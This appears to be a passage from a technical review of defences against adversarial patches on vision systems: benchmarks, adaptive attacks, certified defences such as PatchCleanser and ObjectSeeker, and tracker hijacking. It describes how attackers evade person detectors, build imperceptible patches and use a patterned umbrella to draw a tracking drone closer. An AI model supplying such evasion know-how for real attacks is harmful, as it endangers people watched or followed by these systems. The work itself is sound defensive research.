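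This helps to explain why the most accurate locator in the benchmark did not give the best protection. Against patches from TC-EGA, a method that generates repeating textures, NAPGuard had an IoU of 49.23% and an AP of 68.20%. NutNet's IoU was slightly lower, at 43.79%, but its AP was higher, at 80.16%. Against T-SEA patches, PAD's IoU was less than a third of NAPGuard's (23.88% and 77.18%), yet its AP was only about six points lower. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether the detector still finds the person.

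They also suggest comparing two versions of the IoU score to tell whether a defence tends to mask the background. One version pools the pixels of all images, and the other averages the scores of individual images. If the pooled score is lower, they argue, the defence is probably masking large harmless areas, as PAD does. But this rule is not reliable. NutNet's pooled score is the higher of the two, so it should seldom mask the background, yet Zheng and colleagues concluded from the tests on clean images that it often does.

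Larger patches were easier to find, but the defended detectors still did worse against them, probably because a large patch also hides more of the person.

### Patches unlike the training examples

Naturalistic patches were the hardest for the defences to remove. The benchmark includes two kinds, both pictures of dogs: GNAP, from an older type of image generator, and DM-NAP, from a diffusion model. Against GNAP, SAC lowered the detectors' AP by 0.01 points and NutNet raised it by 7.02. Against T-SEA patches, SAC raised AP by 12.22 points and NutNet by 31.46.

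These gains are small partly because the attacks are weak. Without a defence, AP was 73.48% under GNAP and 71.23% under DM-NAP, compared with 36.57% under T-SEA, so there was much less damage to repair. NutNet's final score was higher against both naturalistic patches than against T-SEA. An attacker trying to evade a camera protected by NutNet would therefore do better with the conspicuous T-SEA patch, although people nearby would be more likely to notice it.

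Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how much these patches differ from other patches. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which captures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a standard network extracts. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the distance was 56.59 between T-SEA and the method behind the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues, and about 150 between T-SEA and each of the two naturalistic kinds.

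The most persuasive case is TC-EGA, whose patches aren't naturalistic. Those made against YOLOv2 were also far from the other ordinary patches. On that detector, NAPGuard scored 72.87% against T-SEA, 55.92% against DM-NAP and 47.48% against TC-EGA. Although NAPGuard was built specifically to find naturalistic patches, it did worse against TC-EGA's unusual abstract pattern than against DM-NAP's picture of a dog.

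If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training examples should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on 60% of their images and reported an average gain of 15.09 points. Without SAC's recovery against AdvCloak, mentioned earlier, the average is about 12.5.

The new training set left out two kinds of patch, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, so results against them are the best test of whether retraining helps against unseen patches. NAPGuard gained about 21 points against each. Ad-YOLO gained 29 points against AdvTshirt but only 4 against AdvCloak, where it scored just 22.36%. For the other attacks, Zheng and colleagues describe splitting the images, rather than the patches, between training and testing, so the retrained defences may have seen the same patches in different photographs.

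Older collections of patches helped less than the new one. NAPGuard's score against AdvCloak fell from 52.21% to 43.85% after retraining on Apricot, which has 60 kinds of patch in 1,011 images. SAC reached 63.19% after training on GAP, which has only 25 kinds of patch but 9,266 images, and 71.29% after training on the new collection. Variety alone can't explain these results, since Apricot has more kinds of patch than GAP. The new collection is also much larger than either, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and variety.

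Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested a harder version of the same problem. Their system detects patches but doesn't remove them. A standard vision network turns the picture into a list of features, and a simple classifier uses those features to decide whether the picture contains a patch. They pasted ten published patches into photographs from ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best combination of network and classifier was right about 99% of the time.

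They then trained the classifier on one patch and tested it on the other nine, repeating this for each of the ten. A different combination now did best, averaging 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. The AdaBoost classifier, which had done best on familiar patches, was among those that lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones, so an engineer who tested only with familiar patches would have chosen the wrong system.

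Average accuracy on COCO also varied with the training patch, from 73% to 86%. Random changes to the training pictures, such as altered colours or missing squares, helped little. When Kumar and Agarwal added noise to the test images, accuracy on unseen patches fell by another five or six points. Training on a single patch is unusually restrictive, and a defender with dozens of examples should do better. But all ten patches were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could design a new one to evade the defence would have an easier task.

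### A trial with printed patches

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees and under five light levels. The attacks weakened with distance, with AP rising from 60% to 85%. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences.

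Defences that had done well on image files generally did well here too. PAD was the exception, and several others overtook it. It removed the patches, but it also tended to misidentify people as patches and erase them. PAD looks for regions that differ from their surroundings, and a person in front of a plain wall is such a region.

The trial produced 540 frames, or 18 per patch, which is too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light. The results are still reasonable evidence that printing does not ruin these defences, and that PAD's second place in the digital ranking may not hold in use.

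Kang and colleagues ran a separate physical test of DIFFender on ten kinds of object, with 256 frames for each condition. They made the adversarial patterns digitally, then put stickers on the real objects in the same places. With the camera facing the object, the classifier's accuracy was 28.9% without the defence and 80.9% with it. At other angles and distances, accuracy with DIFFender was between 73.8% and 77.7%.

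### How demanding were the adaptive attacks?

Zheng and colleagues also included adaptive attacks in the benchmark and found that these could substantially bypass existing defences, to varying degrees. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained relatively robust. DIFFender was less affected than NutNet, which won the static comparison. The researchers also consider Jedi and Z-Mask relatively robust, because a patch with low entropy or ordinary activations tends to be a weak attack.

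The differences between defences may partly reflect how much effort went into each attack. Their supplementary material describes the attacks as follows.

| Defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender, NutNet | A copy of the attack in the defence's original paper |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | The attacker adds the defence's output to the loss and follows its gradients |
| LGS | The attacker adds a penalty for patches that are not smooth |
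| PAD | The attacker keeps the patch similar to its surroundings in content and appearance |

For five of the nine defences, the test therefore repeats attacks that the designers had already tried. Tramèr and colleagues found that such attacks were often too weak, so surviving one again adds little evidence that a defence is strong.

PAD's result is even harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which PAD uses to draw its masks and which they say has no traceable gradients. They therefore attacked the two clues that PAD relies on instead of SAM. But PAD's resistance may only mean that its gradients are obfuscated. SAM is a neural network, so an attacker could try to compute gradients through it, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for any hard selection steps.

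A score-based attack, which needs no gradients, is also possible. At 30 seconds per image, 10,000 trials would take about 83 hours on one machine. That is inconvenient for a researcher with nine defences to test, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

LGS shows that the static ranking can mislead. It came fourth with a mean of 71.58%, ahead of much newer and more complicated methods, although Chiang and colleagues had already broken the original version on image classification. The benchmark's version fills suspicious regions instead of darkening them, but it has the same weakness against smooth patches and was fairly easy to bypass once the attacker included smoothness in the loss.

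A defence can also be "relatively robust" and still give little protection. DIFFender had the lowest mean score under static attack, so the detector would still miss many people even if an adaptive attacker could hardly reduce that score. Zheng and colleagues had to reconstruct DIFFender because the published code was incomplete, which may partly explain its low rank.

### Does randomness protect diffusion-based defences?

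Kang and colleagues argue that the random noise in DIFFender's diffusion model makes the defence hard to attack, and *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), a later paper on DIFFender, repeats the claim. Kang and colleagues tested the defence with a 100-step attack that used BPDA and expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method for random defences, on 512 images that the classifier had originally classified correctly.

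Two of their results suggest that this attack was too weak. With the Swin-S classifier, DIFFender's accuracy was 93.8% on clean images and 94.5% under an adaptive version of the patch attack of Brown and colleagues. The attack didn't lower accuracy, either because the defence is strong or because the search for an effective patch was poor.

The other clue comes from LGS, which Kang and colleagues attacked with BPDA in the same comparison. LGS kept 55.5% accuracy with the Inception-v3 classifier, whereas Chiang and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to 14% or less by computing the gradient of the darkening step directly. The patches may have differed in size, but the gap is large enough to doubt that BPDA found the best attack on the other defences.

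Researchers who study DiffPure and other defences that purify the whole image have had similar doubts. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most designers of such defences had treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack. BPDA is convenient to use but isn't necessarily the strongest attack.

Besides the unstable gradients and randomness described earlier, *DiffAttack* (2023) names a practical obstacle to attacking these defences, which is that storing all the denoising steps takes too much memory. Its authors addressed this by processing the chain in segments. They also changed the objective to

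$$\max\;\mathcal{L}_{cls}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{dev},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ is large when the classifier is wrong, $\mathcal{L}_{dev}$ is large when the diffusion model's reconstruction goes off course, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The added term gives the attacker something to aim at inside the defence, not only at the end of it.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested DiffPure and a similar defence, GDMP, using exact gradients through the whole system, averaged over the random noise. Both defences did worse than their designers had claimed. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient.

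Kang and colleagues suggest, in the case of DIFFender, that a longer diffusion process helps against adaptive attacks because it adds more randomness. In *ADBM*'s experiments on DiffPure, adding more noise did increase robustness, but it reduced clean accuracy. The number of denoising steps made little difference to robustness with one common way of running the model and a considerable difference with another, so a long series of steps is not protective in itself.

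DIFFender may not fail in the same way, because these four papers concern faint changes to whole images, whereas DIFFender has to find a patch before it repairs anything. But the papers do show that BPDA with averaging, the method Kang and colleagues used, overestimated the robustness of closely related defences.

### Patches that people can hardly see

A static attack from 2025 gives more direct evidence about DIFFender and several other defences. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, set out to make patches that people would not notice. Their program chooses the position with the highest value of

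$$G=\sum_{\text{pixels in patch}}\frac{J}{S},$$

where $J$ measures how much that part of the picture supports the correct class and $S$ how easily people would notice a change there. Changes are hard to see in busy textures, so the program favours textured areas that matter to the classifier.

The patch starts as a copy of the pixels it will replace. At each step, the program scales a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, which makes it lighter or darker but keeps its basic colour. A penalty discourages changes where people would notice them. The finished patch covers 14% of the picture. In a study with 28 people, most of them familiar with adversarial images, participants picked out the altered picture 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for MPGD, an attack that limits every pixel change to 16/255.

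Dutta and Zhang then applied six defences to pictures designed to make a classifier output "toaster". Two of them have not come up before: Jujutsu, which finds patches with saliency maps, and DiffPAD, which uses a diffusion model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each defence processed the pictures.

| Defence | Patch of Brown and colleagues | MPGD | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
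| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Digital Watermarking | 1.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

All six defences depend on the patch standing out in some way, and IAP patches don't. In about 70% of cases across four networks, the point that most influenced the classifier's answer lay outside the patch, although the figure was only 54% for the network in this test. Jedi did best, perhaps because it looks for high entropy and IAP tends to use busy textures.

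The attack didn't take any of the defences into account, yet it succeeded against DIFFender almost every time. Kang and colleagues' adaptive attack had left the same type of classifier, ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 83.2%. Their patches may have been smaller, but when an attack that ignores the defence does much better than one designed to beat it, the designed attack was probably not searching well.

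These results matter to a physical attacker only if the patches still work when printed. The patches that got past the six defences were digital, and each was made for a single photograph. To use one physically, the attacker would have to print a piece of the scene with subtle changes in brightness and place it exactly where it would blend in on camera.

The patches that Dutta and Zhang printed came from a modified version of their method. This version started from a picture of a sticker instead of the scene's own pixels, which made the patches visible to people, and it aimed for any wrong answer rather than a chosen one. The average success rate was 70% across five kinds of object, with five photographs of each. The margin of error is wide because the sample is so small, and Dutta and Zhang don't mention any defence in their description of the test. They acknowledge that the method needs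 further adaptation before it works reliably in physical settings.

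## What can be proved about a defence?

The results so far depend on which attacks the testers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network and the defence.

Each certificate concerns one image. For a defended classifier $D$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, it states that

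$$D(x')=y\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ in }\mathcal{A}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains every picture that the attacker could make from $x$. In most of this work he may place one square patch of a given size anywhere in the picture and colour it as he likes, but he must leave the other pixels alone.

Testers can find the certified accuracy, the lower bound on robust accuracy described earlier, by running a certification procedure on labelled test images, without having to try any attacks. As Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) point out in *PatchCleanser*, this figure estimates how well the defence will do in use, but doesn't guarantee the right answer for a particular new, unlabelled picture.

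### Interval bounds

The first certified patch defence, by Chiang and colleagues, uses interval bound propagation. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch could have any brightness from 0 to 1, while each pixel outside it has one fixed value. The method works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit of the network could take.

Most layers compute weighted sums. If input $i$ has weight $w_i$ and lies within $r_i$ of a central value $c_i$, a sum with constant term $b$ lies in the range

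$$\Big(\sum_i w_i c_i+b\Big)\;\pm\;\sum_i |w_i|\,r_i .$$

Suppose a unit computes $2u-3v+1$, where pixel $u$ is outside the patch and has a value of 0.5, and pixel $v$ is inside the patch and can have any value from 0 to 1. The unit's output is then within $0.5\pm1.5$, or from −1 to 2. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, the range becomes 0 to 2. At the end of the network, each class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score for the correct class is at least as high as the highest score for every other class, no patch in that position can change the answer. The procedure repeats this calculation for every patch position. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 784 possible positions in a picture of 32 by 32.

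The ranges are usually wider than they need to be, because the method treats units as independent even when they depend on the same pixels. If two units both copy pixel $v$, their difference is always zero, but the method uses only each unit's range of 0 to 1, so it gives the difference a range of −1 to 1. These errors build up over the layers. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow by using the worst possible scores in the training loss instead of the actual ones.

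Training their largest network on every patch position would have taken almost 15 days, so they trained on a small selection of positions and checked all positions only when certifying. This took 15.4 hours on CIFAR-10. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.3% against patches of 5 by 5 pixels.

Three smaller networks averaged 24.9% certified accuracy and 29.1% accuracy under a gradient attack, so for them the two bounds are close. The gap is approximate because the attack used only 400 images. The three networks averaged only 33.9% clean accuracy, compared with 66.5% for undefended networks. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

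A certificate for a square also covers any smaller shape that fits inside it. Chiang and colleagues checked other shapes with about the same number of pixels as the 5 by 5 square. The largest network's certified accuracy was 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangle, although it was trained using only squares.

### Voting by strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, obtained a much simpler proof by limiting how much of the picture the classifier receives at once. They blank out everything except one vertical strip, use a network to classify what is left, and repeat this for every position of the strip. The final prediction is the class predicted for the most strips.

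A patch can influence only the strips it touches. If each strip is $s$ pixels wide and the patch is $m$ pixels wide, the patch touches at most $m+s-1$ strips. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 strips, because a strip that runs off one edge continues at the other. With strips 4 pixels wide and a patch 5 pixels wide, the attacker can influence at most $5+4-1=8$ of the 32 votes.

In the worst case, the attacker moves all eight votes he can affect from the correct class to its closest rival. Each moved vote reduces the lead by two, so a lead of more than 16 is safe. If "dog" gets 25 votes and "cat" gets 7 on the clean picture, the attacker can reach only 17 to 15, and "dog" still wins. If the votes are 23 to 9, he might reach 15 to 17, so there is no certificate. A lead of exactly 16 could end in a tie, which goes to the class with the lower number on the list, so the certificate holds only if that is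 the correct class.

A picture without a certificate may still be safe, because the calculation treats every strip the patch touches as fully under the attacker's control, even if the strip contains only one column of the patch.

The argument also works in reverse. If the camera's picture produces a lead of more than 16, the network would have given the same answer without a patch, whether or not there has been an attack. The network can still misread a clean picture, so, as Levine and Feizi warn, a guarantee of robustness does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

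In practice, a strip may abstain if it contains nothing useful, or vote for several classes. The proof still holds, because each strip can change the total for any class by at most one.

Wider strips give the network more of the image to work with, but a patch then overlaps more of them. Of the widths that Levine and Feizi tried on CIFAR-10, 4 pixels gave the best certified accuracy. Against 5 by 5 pixel patches, their final result was 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy, far better than interval bounds. Training took 2.5 hours.

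The method is a form of randomised smoothing, which normally has to estimate the vote from a random sample. Because there are so few strips, the program can count every vote exactly, running the network 32 times instead of 10,000 or more.

On ImageNet, the method certified only 13.9% of pictures against a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%. The strips were 25 pixels wide, so the patch could touch 66 of them and the winning class needed a lead of more than 132 votes. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that is roughly 80% of the votes, each based on one narrow strip. Levine and Feizi note that Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) kept about the same accuracy, 14%, under the adaptive attack of Chiang and colleagues. A stronger attack could lower the LGS figure, but no attack with a patch of this size can bring the certified method's accuracy below 13.9%.

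Later work switched to a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of small blocks, to read the strips. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), this version, called Smoothed ViT, ran faster and significantly improved certified accuracy without a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

### Small receptive fields

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) applies the same restriction inside the network. A feature's receptive field is the part of the picture that can affect it. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, each final feature has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the usual input picture, so a small patch can affect most of these features.

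In an experiment with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet picture, classifying each local feature separately gave wrong answers 59.9% of the time on clean pictures and 84.4% of the time on attacked ones. The network's overall answer was wrong on 99.9% of the attacked pictures, partly because the patch produced a few extremely large values that dominated when the network averaged its features.

PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, for example 17 by 17 pixels, so that a patch can corrupt only a limited number of features. If a group of features gives abnormally strong evidence for one class, PatchGuard removes that group before adding up the rest.

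Suppose nine features each give "dog" 2 points and "cat" 1. An attacker who controls one feature makes it give "cat" 30 points and "dog" none. "Cat" would win 38 to 16, but if PatchGuard removes the conspicuous feature, "dog" wins 16 to 8. If the attacker gives "cat" only 5 points to avoid notice, "cat" reaches 13 and still loses. The certification procedure checks whether the attacker would lose in both cases for every possible placement of the patch.

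The drawback is that each feature uses only a small piece of the picture, which lowers accuracy. For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, PatchGuard had a certified accuracy of 26.0% and a clean accuracy of 54.6%. The best undefended classifiers at the time scored between 80% and 90%.

### Masking the picture twice

PatchCleanser avoids this loss by giving an ordinary classifier nearly the whole picture. It covers part of the picture with a mask, classifies the rest, and repeats with the mask in other places. There must be enough mask positions that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is.

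Moving the mask one pixel at a time would require tens of thousands of classifications, so Xiang and colleagues use larger masks and bigger steps. To cover every patch up to $p$ pixels wide with steps of $t$ pixels, the mask must be at least

$$p+t-1$$

pixels wide. A patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 picture is about 32 pixels wide. With steps of 33 pixels, the mask has to be 64 pixels wide, and six positions in each direction are enough. This makes 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the picture.

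In the first round, the program classifies the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. The answers usually agree on a clean picture, because most objects are still recognisable with a small part hidden.

If the answers disagree, at least one mask may have removed a patch. The majority answer may still be wrong, because most of the masks leave the patch visible and the attacker may control those answers. The program tests each mask whose answer differs from the majority's. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one, and classifies the picture again. If all 36 answers match the minority answer, the program returns the minority answer. If no minority answer passes this test, the program returns the majority answer.

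To certify an image, the tester checks whether the classifier is right on the clean image under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 different pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. If the classifier is right every time, no allowed patch can make PatchCleanser return a wrong answer. A patch could do so in only three ways, and each leads to a contradiction.

- All first-round answers agree on a wrong label. But one mask covers the patch completely, and under that mask the attacked picture is identical to the clean one. The classifier is therefore right there, so the answers can't all be wrong.
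- A wrong minority answer passes the second round. But one of the 36 second masks covers the patch. What remains is the clean picture under two masks, which the classifier gets right, so the 36 answers can't all match the wrong label.
- The program falls back on a wrong majority answer. The mask that covers the patch gave the right answer in the first round, so that answer was in the minority and went through to the second round. With the patch already hidden, every second mask also gave the right answer, so the program would have returned it.

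The proof does not depend on what the patch looks like or how the classifier works, so PatchCleanser can use any classifier. Xiang and colleagues compared it with earlier certified defences, including Clipped BagNet and BagCert, which rely on small receptive fields. The table gives the results on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the picture.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
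|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Strip voting | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The same vision transformer scored 84.8% without a defence, so PatchCleanser lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Its certified accuracy was higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier defence in the table. Certified accuracy was about 22 points below clean accuracy because PatchCleanser classifies some pictures correctly when they are clean but misclassifies them under some pair of masks. Two masks can hide up to 16% of the picture, often including the part that identifies the object.

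With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per picture. A faster setting with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. An attacker who cannot change the answer might still slow the system down by causing many minority answers, since each one requires another 36 classifications in the 36-mask setting. In the worst case, a single picture would need more than a thousand classifications.

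Later researchers have kept double masking but changed other parts of the defence. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies the masks either to the picture or to the network's intermediate features. When it masks features, the earlier layers need to run only once. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improves the classifier's training, because a classifier that handles masked pictures better can be certified on more of them. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that can give one picture several labels. It describes PatchCleanser, published four years earlier, as the state of the art among certified defences for single-label classifiers.

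### What a certificate for a detector covers

Object detectors are harder to certify, because their output is a list of boxes of any length. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, certify one object at a time, and only against hiding attacks. If the object's true box is $b_{\text{true}}$, the certificate says that whatever the patch looks like, the output will contain a box $b$ with the correct label for which

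$$\frac{|b_{\text{true}}\cap b|}{|b_{\text{true}}|}>T .$$

The left side is the share of the true box that the detected box covers. In the main tests $T$ is 0, so any overlap is enough, even if the detector finds only a pedestrian's foot. The certificate doesn't guarantee an accurate box, and it doesn't cover appearing attacks.

ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it runs the detector once with everything on one side hidden and once with everything on the other side hidden, which makes 120 partly hidden pictures. If a line does not cross the patch, the patch is completely hidden in one of that line's two pictures. Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker does not need an estimate of the patch's size to do this.

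The detector may find the same person dozens of times in these pictures. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a partly hidden picture if a box from the full picture covers more than 60% of it, and merges the rest into groups. An attacker may control the boxes from the full picture, so the certification procedure has to allow for ObjectSeeker discarding a good box in favour of a bad one.

Suppose a person's true box has an area of 100 and the detector, with the patch hidden, finds a box of area 50 that lies entirely inside it. ObjectSeeker discards this box only if another box covers more than 60% of it, which means more than 30 units of the person. Whether ObjectSeeker keeps or discards the box, some box in the output covers more than 30% of the person. ObjectSeeker certifies the object if it can find such a box for every possible position of the patch.

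An earlier defence, DetectorGuard, gives a weaker guarantee. It does not certify the object's label, and when it detects an attack it raises an alert and makes no prediction, whereas ObjectSeeker never raises alerts. DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 3.6% of clean pictures from the PASCAL VOC collection with one detector and 5.2% with another.

The next table shows certified recall for one square patch covering 1% of the picture. Certified recall is the share of all objects in the VOC test pictures that have a certificate. Both defences used a detector based on the Swin Transformer, set to find 80% of the objects in clean pictures. "Far" means the gap between patch and object is more than a tenth of the picture's width and height.

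| Defence | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| ObjectSeeker, label not certified | 70.8% | 58.0% | 26.9% |
| ObjectSeeker, label certified | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |

The last column matters most for this report's attacks, where someone wears a patch or sticks it on a sign. To remove a patch from the middle of a person's chest, ObjectSeeker must also hide everything to one side of it, or everything above or below. The detector must then recognise the person from what remains. Fewer than a quarter of the objects could be certified, even though any overlap counted as success. On COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, the figure was 11.7%.

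ObjectSeeker lowered average precision (AP) on clean pictures by only about one point. Running the detector on so many pictures takes a lot of computation, but Xiang and colleagues report that with eight graphics cards and other improvements it can process 25 pictures a second. As with Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), combining the boxes may make appearing attacks easier, since one false box is enough.

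### Attacks that fall outside the proof

A proof only applies to attackers who stay within its assumptions, and the most important assumption is the size of the patch. If the patch is larger than PatchCleanser is set up to handle, its masks may all be too small to cover it. The masks can be made larger to allow for this, but then fewer images can be certified. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1% for a patch 32 pixels wide, 46.1% for 64 pixels and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the picture.

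The size of a physical patch in the picture depends on its distance from the camera. Halving the distance doubles the patch's width and height, so a sticker that covers 2% of the picture at first covers 8% when the car is half as far away. The designers would have to choose the masks for the closest distance at which the system still needs to read the sign. ObjectSeeker can run without an estimate of the patch's size, but its certificates still refer to a particular size. Xiang and colleagues explain that no one can certify robustness against an attack of unknown strength.

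The proof also holds only for the patch shapes it assumes. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from a near-square to a thin line across the whole image. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 49.8% with these masks, compared with 68.2% for square patches of the same area.

Each extra patch makes the problem much harder. Against two patches, PatchCleanser must try every combination of two masks, and the certificate requires correct answers under every combination of four. With 36 masks in the basic set, there are 666 combinations to run in the first round and 82,251 to check for the certificate. On 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single patch covering 2%. In a test on 200 VOC pictures, ObjectSeeker certified only 5.1% of objects with patches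 on them, although the two patches together covered 1% of the picture.

*Filtered-ViT* (2025) similarly points out that strip voting's guarantees depend on assumptions about patch size and placement that do not always hold. Its example is medical imaging, where disturbances can be irregular, overlap, or appear in several regions at once.

None of the patch proofs described here applies to a pattern that covers a whole garment. A mask that removes such a pattern also removes most of the person. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that hide the entire object, because no detector could be expected to find it. Unlike a fully hidden object, a person in a patterned outfit is still easy for people to see, but masking can't separate the pattern from the wearer.

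The proofs don't apply to projected light that changes much of the scene, because it would touch every strip and no small mask could cover it. A narrow beam that alters only a small region would count as a patch. Levine and Feizi also tested strip voting against faint changes to the whole picture, for which it has no guarantee, and it did somewhat worse than an undefended network.

Even an ordinary printed patch may not fit the assumptions exactly. The proofs compare two pictures that are identical outside the patch, but a real piece of cardboard can cast a shadow, and a bright one can make the camera adjust its exposure, which changes every pixel slightly. Designers can allow for a shadow by using a larger mask. If the exposure changes, the certificate no longer strictly applies, though a good classifier will usually still classify the picture correctly.

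### Comparing a proof with a test score

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues also covers DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Under one static attack on the YOLOv3 detector with a single patch, ObjectSeeker scored 69.16% AP, while NutNet, the removal defence with the highest average in the main benchmark, scored 87.42%.

NutNet's score does not show that it is the stronger defence, because the score comes from a static attack and could fall against a patch designed to evade NutNet. For objects that have a certificate, ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds even against patches designed with full knowledge of the defence.

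The two defences also have different goals. ObjectSeeker is designed to detect that someone is there. It may detect a hidden person with a box around only the head and shoulders, which satisfies its certificate, but AP counts a box that fits this poorly as both a missed person and a false detection. AP therefore understates how often ObjectSeeker achieves its goal.

ObjectSeeker may not be stronger either. The 69.16% is not a certified figure, and most objects with a patch on them had no certificate in the VOC and COCO tests. An adaptive attack could succeed against many of those objects. NutNet might find more people than ObjectSeeker when both face the best possible patch, but a static test can't show whether it would.

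## Can a tracking system notice an attack by checking what it sees over time?

Most of the defences described so far check each picture separately. But a camera on a car or drone takes many pictures of the same object, and these should be consistent. A pedestrian, for example, should stay tall and narrow, move at walking pace and keep the same label from frame to frame. An attack that fools the detector in one frame may cause inconsistencies over the next few, and several research groups have built alarms to detect them.

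### How trackers follow an object

A tracker that follows many objects usually works on top of a detector. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) describes the common method, tracking by detection. The tracker predicts the next position of each object's bounding box from its recent movement, typically with a Kalman filter, which blends a prediction with a new measurement. It then links each predicted box to the new detection that overlaps it most. Because trackers keep tracking an object for a short time after the detector loses it, *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) counts an attack as valid only if it lasts longer than this period.

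A single-object tracker follows one target that the user selects at the start. It stores a picture of the target, called the template frame. In each later picture, called the search frame, a network proposes boxes that might contain the target and gives each a confidence score. The tracker returns the box with the highest score. Drones that follow a person generally use single-object trackers.

Memory makes a tracker harder to fool with a brief attack, but it can also prolong an error. Suppose an attack makes the detector place a pedestrian's box slightly too far to the left for a few frames. The box still overlaps the tracker's prediction, so the tracker matches it to her track and estimates that she is moving left. Its next prediction is further left still. Once the prediction no longer overlaps her real position, the tracker can't link the correct box to her track, even after the attack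 ends. This is called tracker hijacking. Muller and colleagues give the example of a car whose track drifts to the roadside, so that the vehicle behind treats its lane as clear and hits the car.

An error can grow when the tracker steers a vehicle. A following drone usually judges distance by the size of the box, and if the box shrinks, it flies closer until the box regains its original size. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploit this with a patterned umbrella that makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the pattern. For a camera with focal length $f$, an object of length $s$ at distance $d$ has a length of $fs/d$ in the picture. Let $s_h$ be the person's length, $s_u$ the umbrella's, $d_0$ the starting distance and $r$ the fraction of the umbrella's length that the false box covers. The drone stops when

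$$\frac{f s_u r}{d}=\frac{f s_h}{d_0},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{s_u}{s_h}\,r\,d_0 .$$

A drone that starts 12 metres from a person 1.7 metres tall with an umbrella 1.2 metres across comes to about 4.2 metres away if the tracking box covers half the umbrella's length. If the box covers a shrinking fraction of the umbrella as the drone approaches, the drone keeps getting closer.

### Making the tracker itself harder to fool

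In 2020, Jia, Ma and colleagues proposed defending single-object trackers by repairing their input. Their program estimates the changes an attacker has made to each frame and adds noise that cancels them. Xie and colleagues describe it as a defence against altered pixels in video, and object that it has to compute gradients repeatedly for every frame. The delay is a problem for a drone, because a slow tracker is more likely to lose its target.

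Muller and colleagues raise two further objections. The method assumes that the attacker's pattern reaches the camera exactly as designed, which a printed or projected pattern never does. It also assumes that an attack is always under way, so when there is none, the cancelling noise can pull the tracker off its target.

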